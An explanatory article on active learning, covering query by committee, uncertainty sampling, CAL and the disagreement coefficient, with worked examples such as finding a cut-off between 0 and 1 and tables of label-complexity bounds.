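# Query by committee and disagreement-based active learning

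## Choosing which items to have labelled

Active learning is a form of supervised machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which items get labelled. In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, such as whether an email is spam or whether a molecule binds to a target. Ordinarily, the labelled examples are drawn at random from the data, which researchers call passive learning when contrasting it with active learning. Query by committee, which dates from 1992, is one of the early rules for choosing items. Several models predict the label of an unlabelled item, and the learner requests the true label if their predictions differ. Disagreement-based active learning is the wider family of methods that developed around the same idea.

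People choose which items to have labelled because labelling is slow and expensive. Hanneke (2014) points out in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* that a web crawler can gather millions of pages quickly, but somebody has to read a page to decide whether it is news. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that a minute of recorded speech takes about ten minutes to label word by word, and nearly seven hours to label by phoneme, a single unit of sound. Marking the genes and diseases in a biomedical article often takes a biologist with a PhD. Sometimes the work can be spread across many people. According to Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, 48,940 online workers in 167 countries took more than two years to label ImageNet, the collection of roughly 15 million pictures used to develop modern image recognition. Labelling that needs specialists such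 as radiologists can't be spread across that many people.

Random choice also uses a small labelling budget poorly when the interesting items are rare. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, give the example of a category that covers one text in 1,000 and a budget of 500 labels. More often than not, a random sample of that size will contain no member of the category, and no method can learn to recognise the category from non-members alone.

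### The vocabulary

The *oracle* is the source that supplies a label on request, usually a human expert but sometimes a laboratory test. Much of the early theory assumes that the oracle never errs, but real experts make mistakes, and they charge for their work.

The learner starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of classifiers it can choose from, such as all the straight lines that might separate two kinds of point on a plane. The *error* of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an item drawn at random from the data. Each label rules out some classifiers, and those that fit every label so far make up the *version space*. If all of these give a new item the same label, and the right classifier is among them, the learner can deduce the label without requesting it. If they differ, the item is in the *region of disagreement*, and the learner needs the oracle to label it.

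Active learning tries to reduce *label complexity*, the number of labels needed to reach a given error with a given confidence. Label complexity depends partly on how flexible the hypothesis class is. One measure of this flexibility is the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of items that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible combination. The larger it is, the more labels a learner needs before a good fit to the labelled items reliably indicates a good fit to new ones.

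In the *realizable* case, some classifier in the class makes no errors. In the *agnostic* case, even the best classifier in the class may make errors, because the labels contain noise or the class is too simple for the data, so the aim is an error close to that of the best classifier. One wrong label can then permanently remove the best classifier from the version space, or leave the version space empty.

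### Three ways of asking

A learner can invent any item to ask about, but this works badly when the oracle is a person. Settles recounts how Baum and Lang tried it in 1992 with a neural network for handwritten characters. Many of the images the network generated were hybrids of characters with no recognisable symbol, so people could not label them. Lewis and Gale expected the same problem with text, because a learning algorithm of their day was unlikely to compose legitimate language. Inventing items works better when the oracle is an experiment. In 2004 King and colleagues had a "robot scientist" design and run its own tests of which yeast mutants grow in which chemical mixtures. It spent about a hundredth as much on materials as randomly generated experiments would have, and about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment.

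The second way is to filter a stream. Real unlabelled items arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request each label. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines active learning by this partial control over which part of the data the learner receives information about. The learner has less freedom than when it invents items, but every query makes sense because every item comes from the source the classifier will have to handle.

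In the third arrangement, the learner has a large *pool* of unlabelled items from the start. It scores all of them, requests the label of the item with the highest score, retrains, and scores the pool again. Settles finds this arrangement the most common in applied work, but considers streams useful when memory or processing power is limited, as on a mobile device.

### Finding a cut-off between 0 and 1

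A small problem illustrates the case for active learning. Each item is a number drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Items at or above some unknown cut-off are positive, and items below it are negative. The hypothesis class is the set of all possible cut-offs, and the problem is realizable because one of them labels every item correctly. The VC dimension is 1 because a single item can be given either label, but no cut-off makes the lower of two items positive and the higher one negative.

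After a few labels, the version space is the gap between the highest item labelled negative and the lowest labelled positive. A cut-off anywhere in that gap misclassifies only the items between it and the true cut-off, so its error is at most the width of the gap.

If items are chosen for labelling at random, the labelled points lie about 1/n apart after n labels, so the gap around the true cut-off is on the order of 1/n wide. Reaching an error of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 labels. Nearly all of these labels are wasted, because the learner could already have deduced them. Once the gap is 0.01 wide, for example, 99 in 100 random items fall outside it.

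Bisection always queries the midpoint of the gap. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.37. The oracle labels 0.5 positive, so the cut-off lies between 0 and 0.5. It labels 0.25 negative, which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. It then labels 0.375 positive and 0.3125 negative, so after four labels the gap runs from 0.3125 to 0.375, a sixteenth of the original interval. Each label halves the gap, so its width is 1/2^k after k labels and 1/1024, just under 0.001, after ten.

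| Error wanted | Random labels, order of magnitude | Labels by bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

*Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) makes the comparison in the last row. In general, for an error of ε, random labelling needs about 1/ε labels and bisection needs about log₂(1/ε). Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many labels with random labelling, but only three or four more with bisection. The literature calls this an exponential saving.

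All three ways of asking can achieve this saving. A learner that invents items asks about 0.5 and then 0.25. A learner with a pool draws 1,000 unlabelled numbers, sorts them and bisects the list, again for about 10 labels. A learner with a stream cannot pick the midpoint, so it requests a label whenever a new number falls anywhere inside the current gap. The k-th number to arrive has a probability of about 2/k of being the closest yet to the cut-off on its own side, and adding these probabilities over the first 1,000 numbers gives about 14 requests. The final gap is exactly the one that 1,000 labels would have left, because the other 986 or so labels could be deduced. Skipping items whose labels can be deduced therefore achieves almost the whole saving, and searching for the best question adds little. With either a pool or a stream, the learner still needs about 1,000 unlabelled items.

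Bisection does not work for every problem. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, considers positive items that fill an interval with two ends instead of everything above one cut-off. If the interval covers a fifth of the data, a handful of random labels will turn up a positive item, and bisection then finds both ends. If it covers a thousandth, finding it takes on the order of 1,000 labels however the learner chooses them, because each negative label rules out only a small fraction of the places where the interval could be. Active learning then needs about as many labels as passive learning.

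According to Zhu, the theory typically shows exponential savings only for fairly simple hypothesis classes and under favourable noise. Practical results up to 2014 were just as mixed. Hanneke reports successes, but also an equally large number of applications in which active methods brought no benefit, and some in which they did worse than random labelling.

### One unsure model, or several that differ

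Outside toy problems nobody can see the gap, so the learner needs some other sign that a label would be informative. The simplest is a single model's uncertainty about an item. Lewis and Gale named selection by this criterion *uncertainty sampling*. Their procedure trains a classifier that gives each item a probability of belonging to the category, has a person label the items whose probability is nearest to 0.5, then retrains the classifier and repeats. On the cut-off problem this amounts to bisection if the model places its boundary in the middle of the gap.

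They tested it on the titles of 371,454 Associated Press stories, with ten categories defined by keywords the agency had attached. Each run began with three positive examples and added four labels at a time for 249 rounds, about 1,000 labels in all. Random sampling needed up to 500 times as many labels to match the resulting classifiers. The gap was so large partly because the categories were rare. Each covered between 0.07% and about 0.5% of the titles, so random sampling found hardly any positives. The gain was more modest in an example from Settles, where the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts on an internet forum, with equal numbers of each. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling reached 81% accuracy and random sampling 73%.

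Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and selects items on which they differ. It often chooses the same item as uncertainty sampling, but each method can also choose items that the other would not. For example, if half of all readers would call a borderline film review favourable, every well-trained model gives it a probability near 0.5. Uncertainty sampling selects the review, while a committee that compares probabilities skips it because the models agree. Skipping it is right, since one more label would not reduce the disagreement among readers.

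The opposite case, in which the model is confident but wrong, does more damage. Dasgupta gives an example that uses only cut-offs on a line. The items lie in four groups, from left to right: 45% of the data, all negative; 5%, all positive; 5% in the middle of the line, with the left half negative and the right half positive; and 45%, all positive. A first batch of ten random labels misses both small groups about a third of the time. When that happens, a single model puts its boundary midway between the big groups, inside the third group, and the most uncertain item is always there from then on. The learner settles on a cut-off in the middle of the third group, which misclassifies the whole second group and gives an error of 5%. A cut-off to the left of the second group would have had an error of 2.5%. Further labels don't fix this, because the model is confident about the second group and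 the learner never queries it.

After the same first batch, the version space contains every cut-off between the two big groups. Two models drawn from different parts of that range give opposite labels to the second group, so a committee would send an item from that group to the oracle. The members can disagree even when each assigns its label with high confidence. The method works only if the members differ, because ten models that all put their boundary in the middle of the line would miss the second group just as one does.

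Lewis and Gale acknowledged theoretical failings of the single-model approach, including that it understates the true uncertainty and that an unrepresentative classifier biases the choice of items. They used one model anyway because drawing classifiers at random from a version space, as query by committee requires, looked impractical for real text.

Disagreement can also select items whose labels are of little use. Settles notes that a committee can spend its queries on outliers, which are disputed only because they resemble nothing else in the pool, so their labels don't help classify other items. The narrow interval is a purer example. Until the first positive item is found, the surviving classifiers disagree about every unlabelled item, and almost every label leaves them disagreeing about nearly all the rest. In the cut-off problem, by contrast, one disputed label can settle half of what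 remains in doubt. A learner that only counts dissenting votes may not be able to tell these cases apart. The question for every such method, whether its committee consists of two cut-offs on a line or of large neural networks, is when disagreement identifies items whose labels are worth paying for.

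## Query by committee and why it cuts the number of labels

A disputed item is worth labelling if either answer would rule out many of the classifiers still in the version space. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) measures this value in bits of information. Its algorithm finds valuable items by drawing a committee of an even number of classifiers at random from the version space. It looks for an item that half the members label positive and half negative, requests the true label, and draws a new committee from the classifiers that remain.

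The random draws follow a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each classifier was before any data was labeled. Most of the theory depends on the assumption that the true classifier is also drawn at random from this prior.

### The information in one label

Suppose classifiers with a share F of the version space's probability label an item positive, and the rest label it negative. Because the true classifier is a random draw from the version space, the true label is positive with probability F. A positive label leaves a share F of the version space, and a negative label leaves 1 − F.

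Information theory measures such a reduction by its logarithm. Halving the version space gives one bit, quartering it gives two, and in general cutting it down to a share F gives −log₂F bits. If each possible answer counts in proportion to its probability, the expected information gain is

H(F) = −F log₂F − (1 − F) log₂(1 − F).

The expected information gain from labeling an item is highest, at one bit, when the item splits the version space evenly, and is zero when all the remaining classifiers agree on its label.

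Choosing the item with the highest H(F) directly would require the learner to measure F, which is the volume of part of an irregular shape that may have hundreds of dimensions. A committee avoids this measurement. The probability that one random member labels the item positive and a second labels it negative is F(1 − F), and the reverse is equally likely. The two members therefore disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), which rises and falls with the information gain.

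| Smaller share of the version space | Expected information, in bits | Chance that two random members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A committee of two therefore selects mostly items that split the version space fairly evenly, without having to calculate its volume. It still makes some poor choices. An item that splits the space 90:10 has an 18% chance of being selected, and its label yields less than half a bit of information. When Seung and colleagues add members and require an even vote, the committee selects such items less often, and in the limit of a very large committee every query cuts the version space exactly in half.

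By the same arithmetic, active learning fails when the positive items lie in a narrow interval. If the interval covers a thousandth of the data, only about one in a thousand surviving classifiers classifies a given item as positive, so the expected gain from a label is only 0.011 bits.

### Results for the high-low game and the perceptron

Seung and colleagues worked out the consequences for two small problems. The first, the high-low game, is to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. The expected gain from a randomly chosen label is about 0.72 bits times the width of the gap in which the cut-off could still lie, so it shrinks as the gap narrows. The expected gain from a label chosen by a committee stays constant, because each gap is a scaled-down copy of the one before. With two members, it is 7/(12 ln 2), or about 0.84 bits per label.

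This difference determines how fast the error falls. A random surviving cut-off has an average error of a third of the gap's width. If the items to label are chosen at random, that error averages about 2/(3n) after n labels, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 665 labels. With a two-member committee, each label typically cuts the error to 56% of its previous value, so about ten labels are enough. Exact bisection would take eight or nine. Even querying every item that falls inside the gap yields 0.72 bits per label.

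The second problem used the *perceptron*, a classifier that multiplies each number describing an item by a weight, adds the products and chooses the label by the sign of the sum. One perceptron had to learn the weights of another. The mathematics is much harder here, and Seung and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. For the committee, they also made a simplifying assumption about how similar classifiers drawn at different stages of learning are to each other. They checked the calculations against computer simulations.

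A perceptron's error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels when items are chosen at random, but exponentially when a committee chooses them. Evaluated numerically, the formula in "Query by Committee" gives a two-member committee about 0.75 bits of information per label once labels are plentiful. For a perceptron with 100 weights, each further 100 labels then cut the error to about 59% of its previous value, so a tenfold reduction takes about 440 more labels. With random items, the same reduction would require increasing the total number of labels tenfold.

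However, the advantage comes late, and the two error curves almost coincide while there are few labels compared with weights. At the very start, this is because any item divides the set of possible perceptrons exactly in half, so a committee has no better item to choose.

Larger committees add little. The figures below come from evaluating the formulas for each problem.

| Members | High-low game, bits per label | Perceptron, bits per label in the long run |
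|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

The extra information requires a longer search. In the high-low game, one in three of the items inside the gap splits a committee of two, but only one in seven splits a committee of six evenly. So a committee of six has to examine more than twice as many items to get about 9% more information from each label. In the perceptron simulations, Seung and colleagues found little difference in error between committee sizes, even with a fairly large number of labels per weight.

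Both are toy problems. The 1992 paper left open whether other classifiers behave the same way and whether a steady supply of information always reduces the error.

### A full bit per label and an error that stays high

Statisticians, including Lindley in 1956, had long proposed choosing experiments by how much information they were expected to yield. But Freund, Seung and colleagues used a small extension of the high-low game in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* to show that learning about the classifier is different from becoming accurate on future items.

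In the simplest form, each item has a type, 1 or 2, and a position between 0 and 1, and each type has its own unknown cut-off. The two types are equally common. The version space is now a rectangle whose width and height are the gaps for the two types.

Suppose the learner constructs its own items and always queries the midpoint of the first gap. Each label then halves the rectangle and so yields one bit, the most that any label can. Twenty labels locate the first cut-off to within a millionth but give no information about the second. Half of all future items are of type 2, and a random surviving classifier mislabels a third of those, so the error can never fall below one sixth, however many labels the learner requests.

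Querying the midpoint of either gap gives the same information, so a learner that maximises information may never switch to the second gap. It does not account for which items it will later have to classify.

Query by committee gets this measure from the stream of random items. When the first gap is 0.01 wide and the second is still 1 wide, two random members disagree on one in 300 items of type 1 and one in three items of type 2. About 100 of every 101 queries then concern the second cut-off. A random member mislabels an item with probability 2F(1 − F), which is also the probability that two random members disagree on it, so each type of item is queried in proportion to the errors that remain there. Querying only the items on which two random members disagree gives an expected gain of 0.84 bits per label for any number of cut-offs, and it also reduces the error.

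Filtering also avoids a limitation that Eisenberg and Rivest published in 1990. They proved that for many hypothesis classes, a learner that constructs its own queries cannot save a significant number of labels without information about the data distribution. After any small number of answers, an adversary can shift the data to a region the queries did not cover. A learner that samples random unlabelled items would detect the shift.

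### Two members and a stopping rule

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, turned these observations into a theorem about a committee of two. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw an unlabelled item at random.
2. Draw two classifiers at random from the version space and compare their labels for the item.
3. If they agree, discard the item. If they disagree, request its label and remove every classifier that contradicts the answer.
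4. Stop once more than tₙ items in a row have ended in agreement, and label all future items with classifiers drawn at random from the final version space.

The length of the run depends on the error ε that the user will accept, the permitted probability of failure δ, and the number n of labels so far:

tₙ = (1/ε) ln[π²(n + 1)²/(3δ)].

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, query by committee stops after about 420 consecutive items without a label request if it has no labels yet, and after about 1,340 if it has a hundred.

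Agreement between two committee members can serve as a test of accuracy only because of the assumption about the prior. Under this assumption, the true classifier is a random draw from the version space, like each committee member, so two members disagree with each other as often as either disagrees with the truth. If the error were still above ε, each new item would cause a disagreement with probability above ε, and a run of tₙ agreements would be very unlikely. Each new label gives the algorithm another chance to stop too early, so the required run has to lengthen as labels accumulate. The formula for tₙ keeps the sum of the probabilities of stopping too early below δ/2.

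The stopping rule makes the final classifier trustworthy, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm ever stops. That is the subject of Theorem 1 of Freund and colleagues. It applies when the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension d and every query, whatever the earlier answers, has an expected information gain above some fixed g. With a probability above 1 − δ, the final error is then below ε, the algorithm examines fewer than m₀ unlabelled items, and it requests fewer than n₀ labels, where

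m₀ = max{4d/(eδ), [160(d + 1)/(gε)] × [max(6, ln(80(d + 1)/(εδ²g)))]²}

n₀ = [10(d + 1)/g] × ln(4m₀/δ).

The number of unlabelled items grows roughly as 1/ε. The number of labels grows as the logarithm of that, which is the exponential saving.

### Why informative queries become rare

The proof compares two totals. The first is the information in the labels of all m items that have arrived, including those whose labels the learner never requested. A class of VC dimension d can label m items in at most (em/d)^d different ways, far fewer than the 2^m possible without restriction. Identifying one of these labellings therefore takes at most about d log₂(em/d) bits. Freund and colleagues use (d + 1) log₂(em/d), a slightly larger limit that the total exceeds only with small probability. For d = 10, this limit is about 199 bits for a million labels, and doubling the number of items raises it by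 only 11 bits.

The second total is the information in the labels the learner requested. If each label provides more than g bits on average, this total grows in proportion to the number of queries. But the requested labels are a subset of all the labels, so they can't contain more information than the full set. The second million items add 11 bits to the limit, enough for about 16 queries at 0.672 bits each.

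As training proceeds, the gaps between informative queries grow exponentially. In each gap, randomly drawn committee members agree on every example, and a long run of agreement happens only if their error is small. The algorithm saves labels by requesting them only when the members disagree, and it can stop after a long enough run of agreement.

### The guarantee in numbers

The table assumes a class with d = 10, a guaranteed gain of g = 0.672 bits and a failure probability of 0.05. For comparison, the last column uses a classical bound for randomly chosen labels, which Freund and colleagues quote from Blumer and others.

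| Error wanted | Unlabelled items, upper bound | Labels with a committee of two, upper bound | Random labels, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83 million | 3,700 | 83,000 |
| 0.0001 | 13 billion | 4,500 | 13.6 million |

The theorem proves an exponential saving in the sense that reducing the error a hundredfold adds about 800 labels to the bound for query by committee but multiplies the bound for random labelling by more than 160.

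The bounds are nearly useless for predicting how many labels a project would need. In the high-low game, where the true behaviour is known, the theorem's bound with d = 1 and g = 0.84 is about 490 labels for an error of 0.01, but a two-member committee typically needs about six. Since every column in the table is an upper limit, dividing one by another does not give the actual reduction in labels either.

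### Which problems supply enough information

Theorem 1 requires a positive g, and Freund and colleagues found one only for a limited family of problems. They call the simplest the parallel-planes problem. A classifier is a point w inside a ball in d dimensions. An item is a direction x and an offset t, and its label is positive if w lies at least a distance t along that direction. Each item corresponds to a flat cut through the version space, and for a given direction the offsets are spread uniformly. Flat cuts through a ball always leave a convex body, one without dents or holes, so Freund and colleagues could search for the convex shape from which the committee learns least, which is two cones joined at their bases. Even for that shape, the expected gain from a query is at least 1/9 + 7/(18 ln 2), or just over 0.672 bits, in any number of dimensions.

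That last property explains why filtering is so useful in high dimensions. Along any given direction, almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near the middle, so a cut at a random offset usually removes very little of the volume and yields almost no information. Two random points in the ball are both likely to lie near the middle, and an item that separates them must then cut there too.

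Extending the result to perceptrons requires strong assumptions. All the classifiers in the initial version space must lie within a cone around some central direction, and the prior and the distribution of items must be close to uniform. Freund and colleagues call the cone condition "annoying" and meet it with an opening phase in which the learner requests the label of every random item. The guaranteed gain depends steeply on the width of the cone, so the guarantee is strong only after the labels of random items have located the answer fairly well. In ten dimensions with exactly uniform distributions, a cone that extends 8 degrees from its centre guarantees about 0.41 bits per query. One that extends 26 degrees guarantees only 0.0035, which would multiply the bound on labels by about 200.

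In their earlier conference paper, Freund and colleagues argued that the figure of 0.672 bits also applies to any classifier that thresholds a smooth function, including common neural networks, once the version space is small. A smooth boundary looks flat at a small enough scale, so each label makes an almost flat cut. The argument is of little use for the early stages, when labels are most needed, and the 1997 paper listed classes other than perceptrons as an open problem. A positive g is also not guaranteed. Freund and colleagues describe a version space made of two distant clusters, one with nearly all the probability. Most items that split the version space separate the clusters, and their labels almost always confirm that the more probable one is right. The researchers suspected that such cases are very rare but did not know what would exclude them.

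### When the prior is wrong

Nobody knows the true prior in a real application, but Freund and colleagues prove that assuming a moderately wrong one does little harm. If the true prior makes no set of classifiers more than λ times as probable as the assumed prior does, the bound on unlabelled items rises by a factor of about λ², but the bound on labels rises only by a term proportional to log λ. In the ten-dimensional example, a prior that is wrong by a factor of ten raises the bound on labels from 3,700 to about 4,500.

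No finite λ covers a prior that gives the truth zero probability, as happens when the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class. The committee can then agree on a wrong answer, so its agreement no longer measures its error. *Asking Intelligent Questions* (Sollich, 1995) found that when queries are chosen for maximum information, a learner with a wrong model can settle on a self-confirming hypothesis far from the truth. It keeps choosing questions that are informative only if its model is right, and even unlimited labels don't lead it to the best classifier available. Also using the labels to decide between competing models reduced the problem in Sollich's examples.

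### Sampling the version space, and waiting for a query

The theorem assumes a way to draw classifiers at random from the version space. Ordinary training produces a single classifier that fits the labels, and running it twice does not produce two fair random draws. For linear classifiers, the version space is a convex region, and a random walk inside it will eventually produce fair draws, but each draw takes more steps as the number of dimensions grows. This obstacle led Lewis and Gale to settle for a single model.

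*Query by Committee Made Real* (Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby, 2005) removed most of the dependence on dimension. Whether a linear classifier fits the labels and how it votes on a new item depend only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the subspace spanned by that item and the labelled ones. If the prior treats all directions alike, the learner can walk in this subspace and obtain committee votes with the same probabilities as in the full space. After 50 labels, the subspace has at most 51 dimensions, even if each item has a million features. The reduction also works with kernels, which let linear methods draw curved boundaries. It does not extend to neural networks, whose version spaces lack this simple geometry, so practical committees have to approximate random draws in other ways.

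Even with a fast sampler, queries take longer to find as the learner improves, because the chance of a disagreement equals the error. A learner with an error of 0.001 examines about 1,000 items for every label it requests, and draws two classifiers for each item. Seung and colleagues recognised this drawback and pointed to a method by Kinzel and Ruján that constructs perceptron queries directly. It finds queries much faster and is only slightly less accurate at moderate numbers of labels. But a learner that constructs its queries loses the protection that random items provide, and the method works only for perceptrons.

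Freund and colleagues note that the total number of unlabelled items could not be much smaller, since a learner that requested every label would also need on the order of d/ε items. Web pages cost almost nothing to collect, so needing this many mainly adds computing time. The requirement becomes a limit when unlabelled items are scarce, such as scans of patients with a rare disease.

### When the oracle makes mistakes

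The assumption that every label is correct is the hardest to defend, since a single mistake permanently rules out the true classifier. If an expert has an independent 2% chance of mislabeling each item, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 labels is 87%. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem and suggested that larger committees and finer measures of disagreement might help.

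In *Interactive Structure Learning with Structural Query-by-Committee*, Tosh and Dasgupta (2018) don't delete a candidate that contradicts an answer, but multiply its weight by a fixed factor below one. The true candidate loses weight whenever the expert errs, but its rivals lose more over time, as long as the correct answer to each question is more likely than any wrong one. Under that condition, Tosh and Dasgupta prove that the weight eventually concentrates on the true candidate.

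Query by committee also extends from single labels to whole structures, such as a grouping of animals. An expert could hardly check a grouping of 10,000 animals at once, but can easily say whether two of them belong together. The algorithm draws two complete groupings at random according to their current weights, compares them on a small random part of the data, and asks the expert about that part if the groupings differ there.

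## The region of disagreement and how fast it shrinks

Query by committee needs a prior over the classifiers and a way to draw from it at random. A simpler rule needs neither. Cohn and colleagues set it out in 1994, and the literature calls it CAL after the initials of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. CAL requests an item's label whenever at least two classifiers in the version space differ on it, however few the dissenters. The procedure is:

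1. Start with the whole hypothesis class as the version space.
2. Draw an unlabelled item at random.
3. If every classifier in the version space gives the item the same label, accept that label without asking.
4. If any two differ, request the label and remove every classifier that contradicts it.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or the region of disagreement is small enough, and return any classifier that remains.

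In the realizable case, the right classifier always stays in the version space, so any label on which the whole version space agrees is correct. Requesting that label would remove no classifiers. CAL therefore always has the same version space it would have if it requested every label, as Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) point out in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*. This means it never needs more labels than passive learning on the same stream of items.

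The region of disagreement also gives CAL a simple way to bound error. A remaining classifier can err only on items where it differs from the correct one, and all of those items lie inside the region. If the region covers 1% of the data, every remaining classifier has an error of at most 1%. Query by committee needed an assumption about the prior to reach a similar conclusion.

The two methods behave differently on items that split the version space unevenly. Suppose 1% of the version space labels an item positive and 99% labels it negative. CAL requests the label whenever such an item arrives, while a committee of two random members requests it only about 2% of the time. In the lecture slides *Active learning*, Tosh uses the field's terms for the two styles, calling CAL "mellow" because it accepts any item whose label it cannot deduce and query by committee "aggressive" because it looks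 for informative items.

On the cut-off problem, a mellow learner requests few extra labels. CAL behaves like the stream learner that requests a label whenever a number falls inside the gap, which happens to the k-th number with a probability of about 2/k. Over m numbers, that makes about 2 ln m requests, or 18 labels for 10,000 items and 27 or 28 for a million. In *Active Learning*, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) derive the same logarithmic growth from how fast the gap shrinks. Half of the requested numbers fall in the middle half of the gap, and each of those removes at least a quarter of it, so the gap shrinks geometrically even though the learner never aims for the midpoint.

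### Testing whether an item is in dispute

A version space usually contains infinitely many classifiers, so a program can't check them one by one. Tosh describes a way to test whether an item is in the region of disagreement using only an ordinary training procedure. The learner adds the item to its labelled data as a positive and trains a classifier, then does the same with the item as a negative. If both runs find a classifier that fits all the data, the item is in the region. If only one does, the learner can deduce that the item has the label used in that run.

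The test depends on a training procedure that finds a classifier that fits the data whenever one exists. Such procedures exist for linear separators. With a neural network, training may fail even when such a classifier exists.

Cohn and colleagues expected most applications to approximate the region, since its exact shape is complicated even for rectangles in a plane, where negative examples near the corners remove small pieces of it. An approximation that is too large leads the learner to request some unnecessary labels, but one that is too small keeps it from ever querying part of the data.

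Their first attempt with a neural network made the second mistake. Like uncertainty sampling, it relied on the uncertainty of a single model, and it treated every item with an output between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. In their example, the positive items formed two separate areas, and the initial random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds of queries, the network still missed that area.

Cohn and colleagues replaced the single network with two that fit the known labels. One classifies as much of the data as positive as it can, the other as little as it can, and the learner requests labels for the items on which they differ. The pair is in effect a committee of two, chosen to be as far apart as possible instead of at random. Any finite committee finds only part of the region of disagreement, because a classifier outside the committee may label an item differently even when all the members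 agree.

### The disagreement coefficient

The number of labels CAL needs depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as bad classifiers drop out. The region can be large even if every remaining classifier is nearly right, because they may all be wrong in different places. In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient* to measure this.

Its definition starts from a distance between classifiers. The distance between h and h′ is the probability that they give different labels to an item drawn at random from the data. Let h* be the right classifier and let B(h*, r) be the set of all classifiers within distance r of it. DIS(B(h*, r)) is then the region of disagreement of that set, meaning the items on which at least two of its members differ. The disagreement coefficient is

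θ = the largest value of P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r over all r between 0 and 1,

or, strictly, the least upper bound, in case the ratio approaches a limit that it never reaches. Once every remaining classifier has an error of at most r, at most a share θr of the data is still in dispute. With θ = 2 and errors of at most 1%, that is 2% of the items. With θ = 50 it could be half of them.

The disagreement coefficient θ depends on the hypothesis class, the data distribution and the correct classifier. Because the learner does not know the correct classifier, θ is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

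For cut-offs, θ = 2. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.37, the data are uniform and r is 0.05. The cut-offs within r of the true one run from 0.32 to 0.42, and they disagree about everything in between, which is 0.10 of the data. Dividing that fraction by r gives 2. The ratio is the same for any small r and any smooth distribution of the data, because the definition measures distances in probability.

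**Intervals.** Suppose the positive items fill an interval that covers a share w of uniform data. When r is well below w, a classifier within distance r can move either end of the interval by up to r in either direction. This puts 2r of the data in dispute at each end, so the ratio is 4. Once r reaches w, tiny intervals anywhere on the line are also within distance r, because each misclassifies only the share w of positive items plus its own negligible width. Together they cover the whole line, so every item is in dispute and the ratio is 1/w. The coefficient is therefore the larger of 1/w and 4, the value Tosh gives.

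For linear separators, suppose the items are spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions and each classifier is a flat boundary through the centre. Two boundaries at an angle φ to each other differ on a share φ/π of the sphere, so a classifier at distance r from the true one is tilted by πr. The classifiers within distance r therefore dispute the items within an angle πr of the true boundary. In high dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies close to any such boundary, at a typical distance of 1/√d, so even a thin band around the boundary holds many items. For small r, the band holds a share of about 2.5√d × r. According to Wiener and colleagues, Hanneke's 2007 analysis placed the coefficient of r within a factor of 4 of π√d, which agrees with this estimate.

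In 100 dimensions, θ is about 25. When the remaining boundaries may still be wrong on 10% of items, they disagree about nearly every item. At 1% they disagree about roughly a quarter of items, and at 0.1% about one in 40. CAL therefore saves almost no labels at the start and many later, much as the two-member committee did with perceptrons.

Linear separators can also behave well on real data, which are not uniform on a sphere. Wiener and colleagues cite a result that θ is finite if the density of the data is bounded, the data occupy a bounded area, and the true boundary passes through them at a point where the density is continuous. The last condition excludes a boundary that barely touches the data, and the narrow interval below illustrates why.

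### Halving the region, round by round

Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz bound the number of labels requested by a slightly simplified version of CAL that works in rounds. In each round, it collects k random items from the current region of disagreement, requests all k labels, and only then updates the version space. Suppose first that the hypothesis class is finite, with N classifiers.

Let Δ be the probability of the region at the start of a round. Consider a classifier in the version space whose error is above Δ/(2θ). All its mistakes lie inside the region, so on items drawn from the region it errs with a probability above 1/(2θ). The chance that it fits all k labels is then below

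(1 − 1/(2θ))^k ≤ e^(−k/(2θ)).

If R rounds are planned and the permitted failure probability is δ, setting k = 2θ ln(RN/δ) makes this chance at most δ/(RN). At most N classifiers could survive this way in each of the R rounds, so with probability at least 1 − δ, none does in any round.

Every classifier left after the round is within Δ/(2θ) of the right one. By the definition of the disagreement coefficient, these classifiers dispute at most θ × Δ/(2θ) of the data, which is Δ/2. Each round thus halves the region. After R = log₂(1/ε) rounds it covers at most ε of the data, no remaining classifier has an error above ε, and the learner has requested

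2θ ln(RN/δ) × log₂(1/ε) labels.

For 10,000 evenly spaced cut-offs, an error of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this bound comes to ten rounds of 59 labels, or 590 labels. The corresponding bound for random labels, ln(N/δ)/ε, is about 12,200. For an error of 0.0001, the two bounds are 840 and 122,000. CAL actually needs about 14 labels for the first error and 18 for the second, so its bound is loose by a factor of more than 40, but both the bound and the actual number grow roughly in line with log(1/ε).

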